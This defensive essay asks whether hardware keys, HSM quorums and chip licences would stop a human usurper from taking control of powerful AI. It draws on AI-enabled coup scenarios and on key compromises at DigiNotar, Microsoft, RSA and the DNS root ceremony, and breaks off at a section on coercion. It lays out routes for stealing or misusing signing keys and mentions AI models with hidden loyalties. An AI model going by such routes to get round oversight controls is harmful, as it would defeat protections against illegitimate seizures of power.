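# Hardware keys and AI chip licences: whether seizing them can replace recruiting the people who hold them

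## What hardware keys do and how to count the people they require

Hardware keys are physical devices that hold or unlock the secrets a computer system uses to distinguish genuine orders from forged ones. The chip in a bank card is one example. Larger devices of the same kind protect payment networks and identity systems, and an artificial intelligence (AI) developer can use them to control who may release a model, copy it or switch off its safeguards. Some researchers also want to license AI chips, so that a chip can compute only with a signed message that expires and needs renewing.

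Part of the appeal of hardware keys is political. When an action requires several people's keys, a small group that wants to use a powerful AI system for its own ends has to win those people over, unless it can get the keys another way. A key is an object or a number, so the group could steal the object, copy the number, threaten the holder, or take over the office that issues new keys. How well hardware keys protect against such a group depends on how many people must still knowingly and freely help it after it has looked for every way to do without them.

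### Keys, signatures and cards

Suppose an AI developer has finished a new model, and the servers that store it will release it only after receiving a signed approval. Five senior employees each carry a smart card, and any three of the cards together produce the approval.

The approval uses a key pair, two related values that a computer generates together. One half, the signing key, stays secret, while the developer can give the public half to anyone. A signature is a number computed from the message and the signing key, and anyone who has the public half can check it. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest schemes of this kind, the public half could be the numbers 33 and 3, and the secret half the number 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises it to the seventh power and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, a server raises 16 to the third power, divides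 by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the message. Anyone could work out the secret 7 here, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a way to factor those in a practical time on an ordinary computer.

A valid signature proves that somebody used the signing key, but not who used it or whether they acted freely.

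The signing key in the example stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), where the approval goes in and the signature comes out. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines an HSM as a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and does the cryptographic computing itself. A second definition in the entry adds that the device resists intrusion and shows evidence of tampering. The Australian government's entry of the same name says HSMs are usually found in payment systems, digital identity, and public key infrastructure, which, for instance, lets a browser check that it has reached the right website.

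Each smart card is a token, a physical object that someone must present before the system acts, and the employee who carries it is a keyholder. Most such cards also need a PIN. The three-of-five rule is a quorum, written in general as m of n. With n fixed, raising m means fewer refusals can block a usurper, but the developer can also afford to lose fewer cards. Under three of five, a usurper who relies on persuasion needs three keyholders to agree, three refusals block them, and the developer can lose two cards and still work. Under five of five, one refusal is enough to block the usurper, but one lost card locks everyone out.

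Designers can enforce a quorum in two ways. In the first, the HSM keeps the whole signing key and signs only when enough cards are presented. Someone who steals three cards can then use the key only through that HSM, where it stands, and only for as long as they can reach it. In the second, the designers split the key into five shares, one per card, so that any three cards recover it. They pick a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and store one other point of the parabola on each card. Three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but two points are consistent with every possible key, so two cards reveal nothing. Someone who steals three of these cards can rebuild the key and use it anywhere.

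If a card goes missing, the developer revokes it by setting the HSM to ignore it. If the signing key itself has leaked, the developer has to make every server stop accepting the matching public key and generate a new pair. In both cases, revocation works only if someone notices the loss, the issuing authority acts, and the change reaches the devices before the thief has finished. The issuing authority is the body that creates, renews and withdraws keys and cards. In the example, it is a single administrator in the developer's security team.

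### Why the number of people matters

The case for counting people comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 through Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They begin by observing that even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers have to carry out orders, civil servants have to run the offices, workers have to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence could end this dependence. Leaders could replace soldiers and staff with AI systems loyal to them alone, or build hidden loyalties into systems that an army or a ministry later deploys. A few people could also keep the strongest capabilities to themselves and use them to outplan or out-hack everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes leaders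 of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to attempt a coup, and argues that in the extreme case one person could succeed without any human support.

Coups have often needed few active participants. Forethought, drawing on a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. In episode *46* (2025) of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson used Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how so few can be enough. Singh describes a coup as an effort to make every soldier believe that the others have already switched sides. The plotters take the radio station and announce that they have won. Each unit stays silent because it hears no one else object. A tenth of an army can win this way even when most of the other soldiers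 would prefer the old government, because none of them knows what the others think.

A requirement for three cards can be a bigger obstacle than the number suggests, even though ten soldiers could take Ghana. In Singh's account, plotters benefit when bystanders do nothing. A quorum requires keyholders to act, so those who are frightened or waiting to see who wins obstruct a coup by not using their cards, as long as the usurper can't get the cards without them.

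Active help is also much harder to find in some countries than in others. Mature democracies rarely see even attempted military coups, which Forethought attributes to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting their colleagues to be loyal too. Davidson told AXRP that an American president would get little help from the armed forces in breaking the law, and that robots built to obey the commander-in-chief would remove this check. Requiring several people to authorise the robots' orders, or the release of the model that controls them, would restore part of it.

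Forethought proposes that large groups of autonomous weapons follow orders only after several people have approved them. AI systems would also need approval from several people before helping with research that someone could misuse to plant a hidden loyalty, and from even more people for projects that use a great deal of computing power. A developer's information security should be "robust against senior executives". A hardware quorum is one way to enforce such rules technically, whereas a written policy would depend on the leader's willingness to follow it. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its proposed safeguards while seizing power, but thinks that nobody could remove some of them alone, including technically enforced terms of service.

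All this is a forecast based on scenarios and on capabilities that the authors placed far beyond those of early 2025, and the smallest coups they cite took place in states with weak institutions. A later forum post, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, applies the argument to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and singles out the hacking of autonomous military systems as a path worth attention. An AI system that is good at breaking into computers can also be used to get at the keys that guard it, at least by someone who already has partial access.

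### Four routes past a key

Someone who wants the developer's approval and lacks the cards can recruit the holders, steal what they hold, coerce them, or control the issuer.

Recruiting means persuading three of the five keyholders to help when they know what the approval is for. If each keyholder has a one in ten chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of recruiting enough of them is one in ten when one can act alone, a little less than one in a hundred when three of five must approve, and one in a hundred thousand when all five must. Each attempt also carries a risk, because a keyholder who declines may report it. The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that keyholders decide independently. A chief executive who picks all five can pick friends, and requiring five cards then gives hardly more protection than requiring one.

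Theft means taking the cards and their PINs, or the signing key if it exists anywhere a thief can reach, without any keyholder's agreement. The thief may still need an employee to open a door or a safe, and that employee counts as a willing participant if he knows he is helping a thief. A keyholder who is tricked into approving the wrong document does not count, because the trickster has in effect stolen the use of the card.

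Coercion leaves the card with its holder, who uses it under threat of violence, harm to a relative, or prison. Coerced keyholders are left out of the count of people required because they don't act freely. The count does include the people who carry out the threat, since somebody has to hold the victims and keep them from raising the alarm.

The fourth route avoids the five keyholders. The administrator who issued their cards can issue three more or change the rule from three of five to one of one. The usurper therefore needs either to get that administrator's help or to take over the administrator's role.

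Theft, coercion and control of the issuer are all forms of seizure, in which the usurper gains the use of a key without the keyholder's free consent.

### The counting rule

A safeguard adds only as many willing participants as the cheapest route requires, where "cheapest" means fewest willing people, whatever the route costs in money or effort. Written out:

willing participants added = min(recruit, steal, coerce, control the issuer)

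Each entry is the number of extra people who must help knowingly and freely on that route, and any route the usurper cannot carry out is removed from the list. A usurper can also combine routes. For example, a usurper who recruits one keyholder, steals a second card and threatens a third person into using theirs needs only one willing keyholder to meet a quorum of three.

Suppose a stricter developer requires all five cards. If no one can steal the cards, threaten the keyholders or capture the authority that issues the cards, the rule adds five willing participants to the number a usurper needs. If one administrator can issue replacement cards, it adds one. If the cards are kept in an office safe that the usurper's existing followers can open, it adds none, even though five keyholders are still listed.

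The textbook defence of a three-card rule, that a dishonest executive who holds one card needs two accomplices, is correct only when the executive has to recruit other cardholders. The executive could instead steal two cards or get two new ones from a compliant administrator. Adding keyholders therefore often gives no extra protection. Requiring seven of nine cards instead of three of five raises the number of cardholders who must cooperate from three to seven, but a single administrator can still issue enough cards to meet the requirement. Money spent on restricting the administrator's powers would do more.

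The count also depends on the usurper, because it includes only people the usurper doesn't already have. Guards who already belong to an armed group add nothing to that group's count, but a chief executive with no armed followers would have to recruit them. Time matters too. If the developer notices a theft and revokes the cards within the hour, stealing them works only for someone who can finish using them before then.

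### Three usurpers

Three kinds of usurper differ enough in what they start with to give different counts for the same device.

An armed outside group has force and committed members but no authority. It can seize a building or a safe, or take a keyholder's family hostage, without recruiting anyone new, so its count against the five-card developer may well be zero. But it cannot hide the attack from the developer, the police or anyone else with the power to revoke, so it has to get what it wants before they act.

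The head of an AI developer normally commands no armed force but has a great deal of authority. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on the sabotage and subversion of AI models, treats such executives as a separate threat from ordinary insiders because they often have the authority to override security controls and can justify unusual access. Forethought likewise expects that chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of the strongest models, on grounds such as productivity. Leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), and a chief executive starts with more reach than such an employee. In the running example, the administrator who issues the cards works for the chief executive, so the count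 is one if the administrator understands the purpose of the new cards and zero if the administrator thinks the request is routine.

The head of a government can combine force with authority. Police can seize equipment under a warrant, a prosecutor can threaten a keyholder with prison, and a minister can replace the leadership of a public body that issues licences. Forethought expects a head of state to be able to demand access to the strongest systems on grounds of national security, with less scrutiny in a war or another emergency. But a head of government does almost everything through other people, including officials who draft the order, officers who serve it, and judges who may stay it. The count includes only those who help knowing what the order is for, not those who go along because they believe it is lawful. A safeguard against a head of government has to make such willing participants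 necessary.

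## Hardware security modules: stealing a key and using it in place

The AI developer in the running example keeps its signing key in an HSM. A thief can try to extract the key and sign with it anywhere, or leave it in place and get the HSM to sign a forged approval. Manufacturers build HSMs to prevent extraction. Whether a thief can use the key in place depends mostly on how the owner runs the device. In the best-documented case, an intruder signed this way more than 500 times with no known inside help.

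### From generation to erasure

The HSM generates a signing key pair internally, using random numbers from a hardware source, and releases only the public key. Nobody sees the private key, including the engineer who started the process, so nobody can write it down or reveal it under threat.

A new key is normally locked until keyholders insert their cards and type their PINs, or a server sends a stored password. The HSM then signs what servers send it over a cable or a network, usually a short digest computed from the approval. Depending on the settings, the key stays unlocked for one signature, for a fixed period, or until someone removes the card or cuts the power.

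This setting can matter more than the size of the quorum. Suppose the developer's three cardholders activate the key on Monday morning and leave it active all week. For the rest of the week, any program that reaches the HSM with the right server credentials can get signatures without the cardholders. An organisation that signs thousands of messages a day has little choice but to leave the key active, but a developer that releases a few models a year could require three cards for every signature.

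Even then, the cardholders depend on the server that sends the request. They may believe they are approving the release of one model while a compromised server sends the HSM a different message. A card reader that shows on its own screen what the HSM is about to sign makes this substitution harder.

The owner also needs a backup, because hardware fails and because the better modules erase their keys when sensors detect drilling, an opened cover, or abnormal temperature or voltage. Erasure keeps the key from a thief who carries off the device, but without a backup the owner would lose it too, so almost every owner has another way to recover the key. The HSM exports the key only in encrypted form, and the secret that decrypts it is stored in a second HSM or in shares on a separate set of cards.

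### What FIPS 140-3 promises

Buyers usually judge an HSM by FIPS 140-3, the four-level standard that the US and Canadian governments use to validate cryptographic modules. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and production-grade parts, and software alone can meet it. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible traces on the casing, and the module must check that an operator has a permitted role. Level 3 adds a check of each operator's individual identity, a strong enclosure, and circuits that erase unprotected keys when someone opens a cover. A Level 4 module must detect penetration from any direction, withstand or react to abnormal voltage and temperature, and require more than one kind of credential from operators.

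These promises cover only the module, not the server that sends it requests, the drawer where an employee keeps a card, or the administrator who does what the chief executive asks. No level requires a quorum for signing. NIST cautions in the standard that conformance is not enough to make a particular module secure. If a request to sign a forged approval arrives with valid credentials, a Level 4 module with an active key will sign it, just as a Level 1 module would.

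### Operators, administrators and backup holders

Manufacturers use different names for the people who run an HSM, but the powers fall into three roles, and a usurper gains something different from each.

An operator can activate a key and ask for signatures. Someone who seizes an operator's card and PIN, or the server that acts as operator, can get signatures for as long as they can reach the HSM. Once the owner cuts off their access, they have no copy of the key, but they keep every message already signed.

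An administrator enrols operators, sets the quorum and replaces lost cards. What a usurper gains by seizing this role depends on the HSM's design. On some HSMs, an administrator can erase a key but cannot use it without the original operators' cards. On others, the administrator can issue new operator cards for an existing key, and so has as much power over it as all the operators together. The running example assumes this weaker design.

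Backup holders keep the encrypted copy of the key, or the cards that unlock it. A usurper who gets both can load the key into their own HSM, where the owner can't log its use or shut it off. The owner may not find out until forged approvals appear. Any count of the cards protecting a key should therefore include the backup quorum. If signing takes five cards but any two can restore the backup, two cards are enough for anyone who also has the encrypted copy and a compatible device.

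Splitting the roles involves more people only if different people fill them. In a small security team, the same engineer may operate the HSM, administer it and keep the backup cards.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs the certificates browsers use to confirm that a website belongs to its claimed owner. Browsers everywhere accepted its signatures, and Dutch ministries, lawyers and notaries relied on its certificates for official business. In 2011 an outsider broke in and used keys held in an HSM. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, gives an unusually full account of how the intruder did this.

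According to DigiNotar's procedures, a forger would have needed several employees to take part. The HSM and the servers that sent it requests were in a room protected by a hand scanner, a PIN and a pair of interlocked doors. When staff approved a certificate request, a second person checked it. To activate a signing key, an authorised employee put a smart card into the HSM and entered its PIN.

The intruder came through the network instead. On 17 June they broke into web servers running outdated software. By 1 July they had reached the protected segment that contained the HSM, and on 10 July, after eight days of attempts, they obtained the first forged certificate. They obtained 198 through one server in four hours that evening. Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates, the last from 20 July. They carried 53 different names, among them Google, Facebook, the CIA and Mossad.

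Breaking into DigiNotar's servers was not enough to sign certificates, because the HSM would sign only with an active key. But some keys were always active, because the servers used them to automatically publish signed lists of revoked certificates. An intruder could therefore use those keys to sign fraudulent certificates. Fox-IT adds that switching off automatic publication would not have been a full defence, since an intruder who controlled a server could have waited until an employee activated a key for legitimate work.

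One of the eight servers issued certificates for retail payments. The intruder compromised it like the others, but DigiNotar said that the card for its key had stayed in a vault throughout. Fox-IT found no signing activity there, and this was the only server whose certificates it could clear. The HSM seems to have stopped the intruder from using the key while it was locked and the card was absent, although the only evidence of where the card was is DigiNotar's statement.

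DigiNotar could not produce a record of when anyone had inserted or removed a card for the other keys. The HSM stored its own log only briefly and lost it whenever it was turned off, which had happened before Fox-IT arrived. The remaining logs were on the servers that the intruder controlled and had tampered with. Fox-IT did not establish exactly how the keys became active, or whether the system could activate them unattended after a restart.

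The intruder is not known to have needed any insiders. Several traces led Fox-IT to internet addresses in Iran, and the route it reconstructed works without an accomplice in the building. Without card records, nobody can rule one out. But the four-eyes rule, the doors and the hand scanner did not force someone who could reach the servers remotely to get anyone's cooperation.

DigiNotar discovered the forgeries on 19 July, when a routine test that had been out of order compared the certificates it had signed with its back-office records and found a mismatch. The company revoked the forgeries it could find and by the end of the month thought the matter was over. *Operation Black Tulip*, a commentary from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, faults DigiNotar for not immediately telling customers or the authorities. The company had missed a forged Google certificate, which somebody used in August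 to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them Iranian. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning his browser had shown him, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 40 days after the last known forgery.

Removing the intruder from the network had prevented new signatures but had not invalidated those already made. This may be the most important part of the case for an AI developer, because a forged approval to release a model does its damage when the servers send the files. Revoking the approval later does not stop a thief who has already copied them.

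Fox-IT concluded that nobody could rely on anything DigiNotar's compromised servers had issued, because the intruder could have made certificates that looked identical to genuine ones. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company, and a director acting for the state took operational control under a power of attorney from DigiNotar's board. The state thus took charge of an issuing authority within a week of the first public warning, but this did not give it control over who accepted the authority's signatures. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar dropped it after the government's announcement, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

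### Keys that got out

The theft of a Microsoft signing key shows how much more a thief can do with a copy of a key than by using it in place. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group Storm-0558, which it links to China. The group had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login passes, the data that lets a user into a mailbox. From May 2023 it forged passes and read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

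DigiNotar's intruder needed a connection to the company's servers for every signature, while Storm-0558 needed only the key and mail servers that still accepted it. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing old keys of this type after doing so manually led to a major outage. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open company and government accounts too.

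Microsoft doesn't know how or when the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including one that an insider had stolen the key when it was created. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, which the group could have reached through an engineer's account. Six months later it acknowledged that it had never found a dump containing the key. No insider is known to have helped, but this is weaker evidence that none did than in DigiNotar's case, where investigators could follow most of the intruder's path.

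State Department staff first noticed odd activity in their mail systems on 15 June, and the next day an alert they had written went off several times. Microsoft revoked the key later that month, after Storm-0558 had already stolen the emails. The group almost immediately started phishing for access to the mailboxes it had lost, which suggests that the revocation worked.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends isolated storage for such keys, with dedicated HSMs where feasible, and accepts that HSMs may not be practical at some scales. An HSM would have made the key harder to copy, but an intruder in control of a server with permission to request signatures could still have used it. The Board also recommends that providers record every pass they issue and reject any pass missing from the record, as Google already does where it can. This helps whether an intruder copies the key or uses it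 in place. DigiNotar's routine test caught the first forgeries by a similar comparison. The method works only if someone who controls the signing server cannot add to the record.

Hackers stole signing keys from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, in early 2022. The hacking group LAPSUS$ published two of the company's code-signing certificates among other stolen files, and criminals used them to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. Both certificates had already expired, one in September 2014 and the other in July 2018, according to NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022), though TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* called them valid.

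ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows could still load software signed with the leaked certificates even though they had expired. Windows normally rejects an expired certificate, and for certificates issued after 29 July 2015 it requires a trusted timestamp showing when the signing took place. Nvidia's newer certificate began on 27 July 2015, so that rule did not apply to it. The stolen keys could sign Windows software but not the firmware inside Nvidia's chips. Even so, an expiry date on a chip licence would have the same weakness if the chip did not enforce it strictly.

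### What AI developers have said

AI developers have publicly described two-person rules for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that access to storage containing weights requires approval from several parties. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. Neither announcement describes a hardware quorum like the one in the running example.

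If ordinary software enforces the rule, the engineers who maintain that software can change it, and a chief executive may need the help of at most one of them. An HSM could hold the key that decrypts the weights and require several cards for each use, so that no engineer could waive the rule alone. This suits a stored copy that people rarely use, but it suits a model in daily service much less well, because the servers that run the model need decrypted weights all day. Someone who controls those servers may not need the key.

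Most usurpers lack the skills of whoever broke into DigiNotar, and hiring someone who has them adds a willing participant. The 2026 cyber evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test how much of an attack an AI model can carry out by itself, which bears on whether that hire is still necessary. If a model could work its way through a company's network unaided, anyone able to run it without its safeguards would need no hired intruder. The head of an AI developer is better placed to run it that way than almost anyone else. Success in a simulated network doesn't establish that a model would succeed against defenders who notice and respond. A hacking model also can't fetch a card from a vault, so if the HSM requires that card for every signature, somebody still has to bring it to the device.

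## Tokens, smart cards and safes: when holding the object is enough

An HSM can check that a smart card is genuine, but not that its rightful holder is presenting it or consents. Signatures have the same limit. PINs, fingerprint readers and safes make theft harder, but the HSM cannot distinguish someone who gets past them from a keyholder who has consented.

### What a thief can do with each kind of token

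A bare card, such as an office badge without a PIN, works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use it until somebody notices the theft and revokes the card. A smart card is more secure because it contains a secret and answers a new challenge from the reader each time. A recording of one session is useless in the next, so a thief normally has to take the card itself, which the keyholder may notice. A keyholder who uses the card only four times a year might not notice for months.

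A PIN stops a thief who has only the card. The chip counts wrong guesses and locks after a few, so a thief with three attempts at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Stealing the card is enough if the thief has also learned the PIN, for instance from the keyholder's notebook. If all the keyholders share one PIN, anybody who has taken part in a legitimate session knows the PIN for every card.

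A biometric token compares the finger on its sensor with a record stored in the token. Someone who takes only the token can't use it, and the keyholder can't write down a fingerprint for someone else to use. But the sensor accepts the right finger even if its owner is asleep or restrained. Many products also accept a PIN when the sensor fails, so they protect no better than a card with a PIN.

None of these tokens protects against an administrator who, as in the running example, can issue a replacement with a new PIN or a newly enrolled finger. The original keyholder may find out when the old card stops working. If the administrator can add a card without cancelling the old one, the new card would show up only in the HSM's records.

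### The theft of RSA's token secrets

A usurper can also go to the company that makes the tokens. SecurID, a token from the American security firm RSA, displays a number that changes every minute. The token computes the number from the time and a secret called a seed. The customer's login server has a copy of the seed, so it can compute the same number and compare it with the one the user types. Users normally type a PIN as well.

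In March 2011 RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, announced in an open letter that intruders had taken information about SecurID from the company's network. He did not say what the information was, but warned that they could use it in a broader attack to make the tokens less effective. In a 2021 reconstruction of the breach for Wired, Andy Greenberg reported that the intruders had reached the server where RSA kept its customers' seeds. They first got in when an employee opened a malicious email attachment, so the only insider known to have helped them did so by mistake.

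Anyone with a token's seed could compute its numbers without taking the token, which kept working for its owner. They still needed the PIN and had to know which user had which token. In June RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped the attack before losing any sensitive data. RSA then offered many customers replacements, nearly three months after its first announcement. Press reports put the number of tokens in use at about 40 million.

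Requiring a quorum of five employees' tokens would have given RSA's customers little extra protection, because an intruder could have taken all five seeds from the same server. Tokens that generate their own secret and never release it avoid this weakness, although an administrator may still be able to replace them.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The Domain Name System is the directory that translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. Signatures on its entries let a computer detect forgeries, and trust in all of these signatures depends on one signing key, the root key. Someone able to use that key could make false entries anywhere in the directory appear genuine, but would still need a way to get them to victims' computers. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its affiliate PTI, which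 also operates as IANA.

HSMs at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, store the key. Each site has a locked room with two safes. One contains the HSMs, and the other contains deposit boxes with the seven smart cards that activate the HSMs. Seven volunteers from the internet's technical community each take home the key to one box but leave the card inside. They cannot be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or the company that publishes the root directory. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a box normally opens only with both the volunteer's key and a staff member's guard key.

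About four times a year, staff and representatives meet to sign the keys that the directory will use in the following quarter. An administrator and an internal witness open the room together. One safe controller opens the HSM safe, and another opens the card safe. Three of the seven representatives then unlock their boxes, and the HSM accepts their cards one at a time, each with a PIN. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) therefore counts at least seven people in four roles. PTI chose the combinations of people so that, if one in twenty trusted people is dishonest, the chance of finding a complete set of colluders is less than one in a million.

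That calculation applies to a usurper who has to recruit the keyholders. The ceremony is weaker against seizure than it looks. The representatives share a PIN, according to PTI, so the PIN hardly ties a card to its holder. The cards and the HSMs never leave rooms that PTI controls. A representative can withhold only a metal key to a box in somebody else's safe, and a locksmith can open the box without it.

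### A broken lock and an empty room

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in El Segundo were replacing the locks on the safes when one safe would not open. The lock registered the correct combination, but the bolt did not move. *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity* (Davies, 2020), a presentation by PTI's president, reports that drilling into the safe took about 20 hours of work over two days, partly because it set off the lock's defences. Three representatives could stay on, and the ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February. One of them wrote in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that drilling is the manufacturer's remedy for a failed lock, and that the instructions and materials are readily available.

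A professional needed those 20 hours with permission and nobody trying to stop him. An armed group would have to hold a guarded building for perhaps that long, with alarms going off, to open both safes and three deposit boxes. It might bring its own locksmith and so recruit nobody, but PTI would know about the break-in long before it ended. Police with a warrant could take as long as they liked, and both sites are in the United States. PTI's own managers could also take their time and would have to explain themselves only if someone asked.

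Two months later the locks worked, but the representatives could not travel because of the Covid-19 pandemic. PTI was due to hold the 41st ceremony on 23 April. Without new signatures, computers that check them would have started failing to find names in July, according to ICANN's *Minutes* (2020).

Davies had described a contingency plan on a network operators' mailing list in late March. About six staff would hold the ceremony with no representatives in the room. They would use three representatives' cards, opening the boxes that held them either with keys the representatives had sent or by drilling. He called this a significant shift from normal operations, but pointed out that PTI's facilities were designed to allow staff-only ceremonies.

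Myasoedov (2020) replied on the list that using the cards without the representatives present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model, and that PTI should avoid it. ICANN's board addressed the same concern when it approved the plan on 16 April. In the minutes, the board repeated that the facilities were "expressly designed" for staff-only ceremonies in a disaster, but acknowledged that holding one might reduce trust in how ICANN looks after the key. To limit that loss of trust, ICANN promised to bring in an outside auditor, publish footage and run a live stream on which absent representatives could raise objections.

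Both sides had a point. The design allowed for staff-only ceremonies, so ICANN was not breaking into its own system. Myasoedov's objection was about what outsiders believed the representatives were for. Anyone who thought the key could not work without them had been wrong since the facilities opened.

Four representatives wrapped their keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them to California, so nobody had to drill the boxes (The Register, *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*). Staff stood in for them while they watched online. Japan Registry Services (2020), which manages Japan's .jp names, later recorded that ICANN had done the work with keys couriered in advance. The staff produced enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three.

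ICANN extended the plan into the following year. Its *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies* described the feedback on the April ceremony as "universally positive". This is ICANN's own summary, but the precautions probably did reassure people. The representatives who took part had agreed to send their keys, which made the ceremony more credible. Activating the HSM did not require their agreement, since the plan provided for drilling the boxes if the keys did not arrive. According to Davies, staff had already drilled the boxes of two representatives who were resigning.

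### Witnesses or vetoes

The representatives can hold up a routine ceremony, but they cannot veto the use of the key, because it can go ahead without them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to drill the deposit boxes if the representatives are unavailable, the existing signatures are about to expire and no keys are at hand. It has no separate rule for representatives who stay away in protest, so managers could treat a boycott as an absence.

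ICANN and PTI also write the rules. A committee of their representatives controls the practice statement and revised it on 6 April 2020 to allow for the contingency plan. The current version lets management approve departures from the normal controls in a disaster, as long as staff document them.

The representatives are better described as witnesses. In *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA expects them to watch the ceremony and attest to the wider community that staff conducted it properly. Davies explains in the presentation that the designers mainly wanted to prevent undetected access, because PTI can replace the root key if it knows someone has misused it. A drilled box or an opened bag would reveal the intrusion at the next ceremony.

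The number of willing participants therefore depends on whether the usurper needs secrecy. Someone inside PTI who wants to use the key without leaving a trace needs seven people: the administrator, the witness, the two safe controllers and three representatives. If leaving a hole in a deposit box is acceptable, the first four and a locksmith are enough. With two people available for each of those four roles, and PTI's assumption that one person in twenty is dishonest, the chance that every role includes somebody dishonest is about one in 11,000. Including the representatives lowers it to about one in three million. Both figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful when they answer to the same management. If the four believe they are carrying out a genuine emergency plan, as the staff of April 2020 were, the usurper needs no willing participants.

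Witnesses are useful only if somebody can act on what they report. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), PTI can publish a temporary root key within 48 hours of discovering a theft. PTI must then give network operators at least 30 days to install the key before relying on it, because systems without it will stop working at that point. Planned replacements take far longer. PTI introduced the next root key in January 2025 and is due to start signing with it in October 2026. A month may be tolerable for the internet's directory, where a forger benefits only while the deception continues, but it would be far too slow for an AI developer whose model has already been copied.

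There are good reasons to deny the representatives a veto. Davies says that spreading the roles around the world to prevent collusion becomes "your worst enemy" when nobody can travel. If PTI had been unable to get past absent representatives in 2020, its last resort would have been to stop signing the root directory, with a high risk of widespread outages. But a usurper can also use the emergency procedure for bypassing representatives, and the people who declare the emergency are the ones a veto would be meant to restrain.

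*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 diagram from before the root directory had a signing key, shows a stronger arrangement in which several organisations each hold a fragment of the key. No organisation could have reached a quorum by drilling its own safe. PTI protects its backups in a similar way. Seven further representatives each keep a smart card in a bank deposit box or similar place, and five of them must bring their cards before PTI can decrypt a backup copy of the key. Staff cannot get those cards from their own premises, but they don't need the backup while a working HSM is in the safe next to the other cards.

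Ceremonies have since returned to normal. A representative writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, reported that a 2025 ceremony was the first to follow the script exactly in their two years in the role. Small departures are evidently routine, so a witness has to judge which ones matter. ICANN appointed eight new representatives in November 2025, according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025). IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) record that people again attended in person in February and August 2026, and that staff destroyed two old HSMs at the August ceremony. PTI has scheduled the next ceremony for 12 November.

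### The Soviet nuclear briefcase in August 1991

In the Soviet nuclear command system, someone holding a token could act only through a chain of people, so taking the token may not have been enough to control the weapons.

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials tried to seize power from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, by isolating him at his holiday residence in Crimea. Officers there looked after his *Cheget*, the briefcase he could use to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. According to *The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman's history of the end of the Cold War arms race, the plotters cut off the residence's communications, which made the briefcase useless to Gorbachev, and the officers then took it back to Moscow. Of the two other briefcases, one belonged to the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who was among the plotters, and the other to the chief of the General Staff.

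The plotters may therefore have had access to all three, but it is uncertain whether they could have ordered a launch. The briefcase was a communications terminal that only sent the leader's permission to the General Staff, where officers had to turn it into launch orders for commanders and crews to carry out. By some later accounts, the heads of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force had agreed to ignore any such order from the plotters. The plotters are not known to have tried to use the weapons, and their coup collapsed within three days.

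If those accounts are right, the plotters still needed at least one of those commanders, and the officers below him, after seizing the briefcases. These people could have learned from the news that Gorbachev was missing and decided for themselves what to make of a valid order. The servers in the running example would release the model as soon as they received a valid signature, no matter who had presented the cards. To get the same protection, the AI developer would need someone between the approval and the release who knows what is going on and can refuse.

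## Forcing a keyholder to cooperate

A usurper can threaten a keyholder who refuses to take part until they give in, and the HSM will then accept their card as usual.

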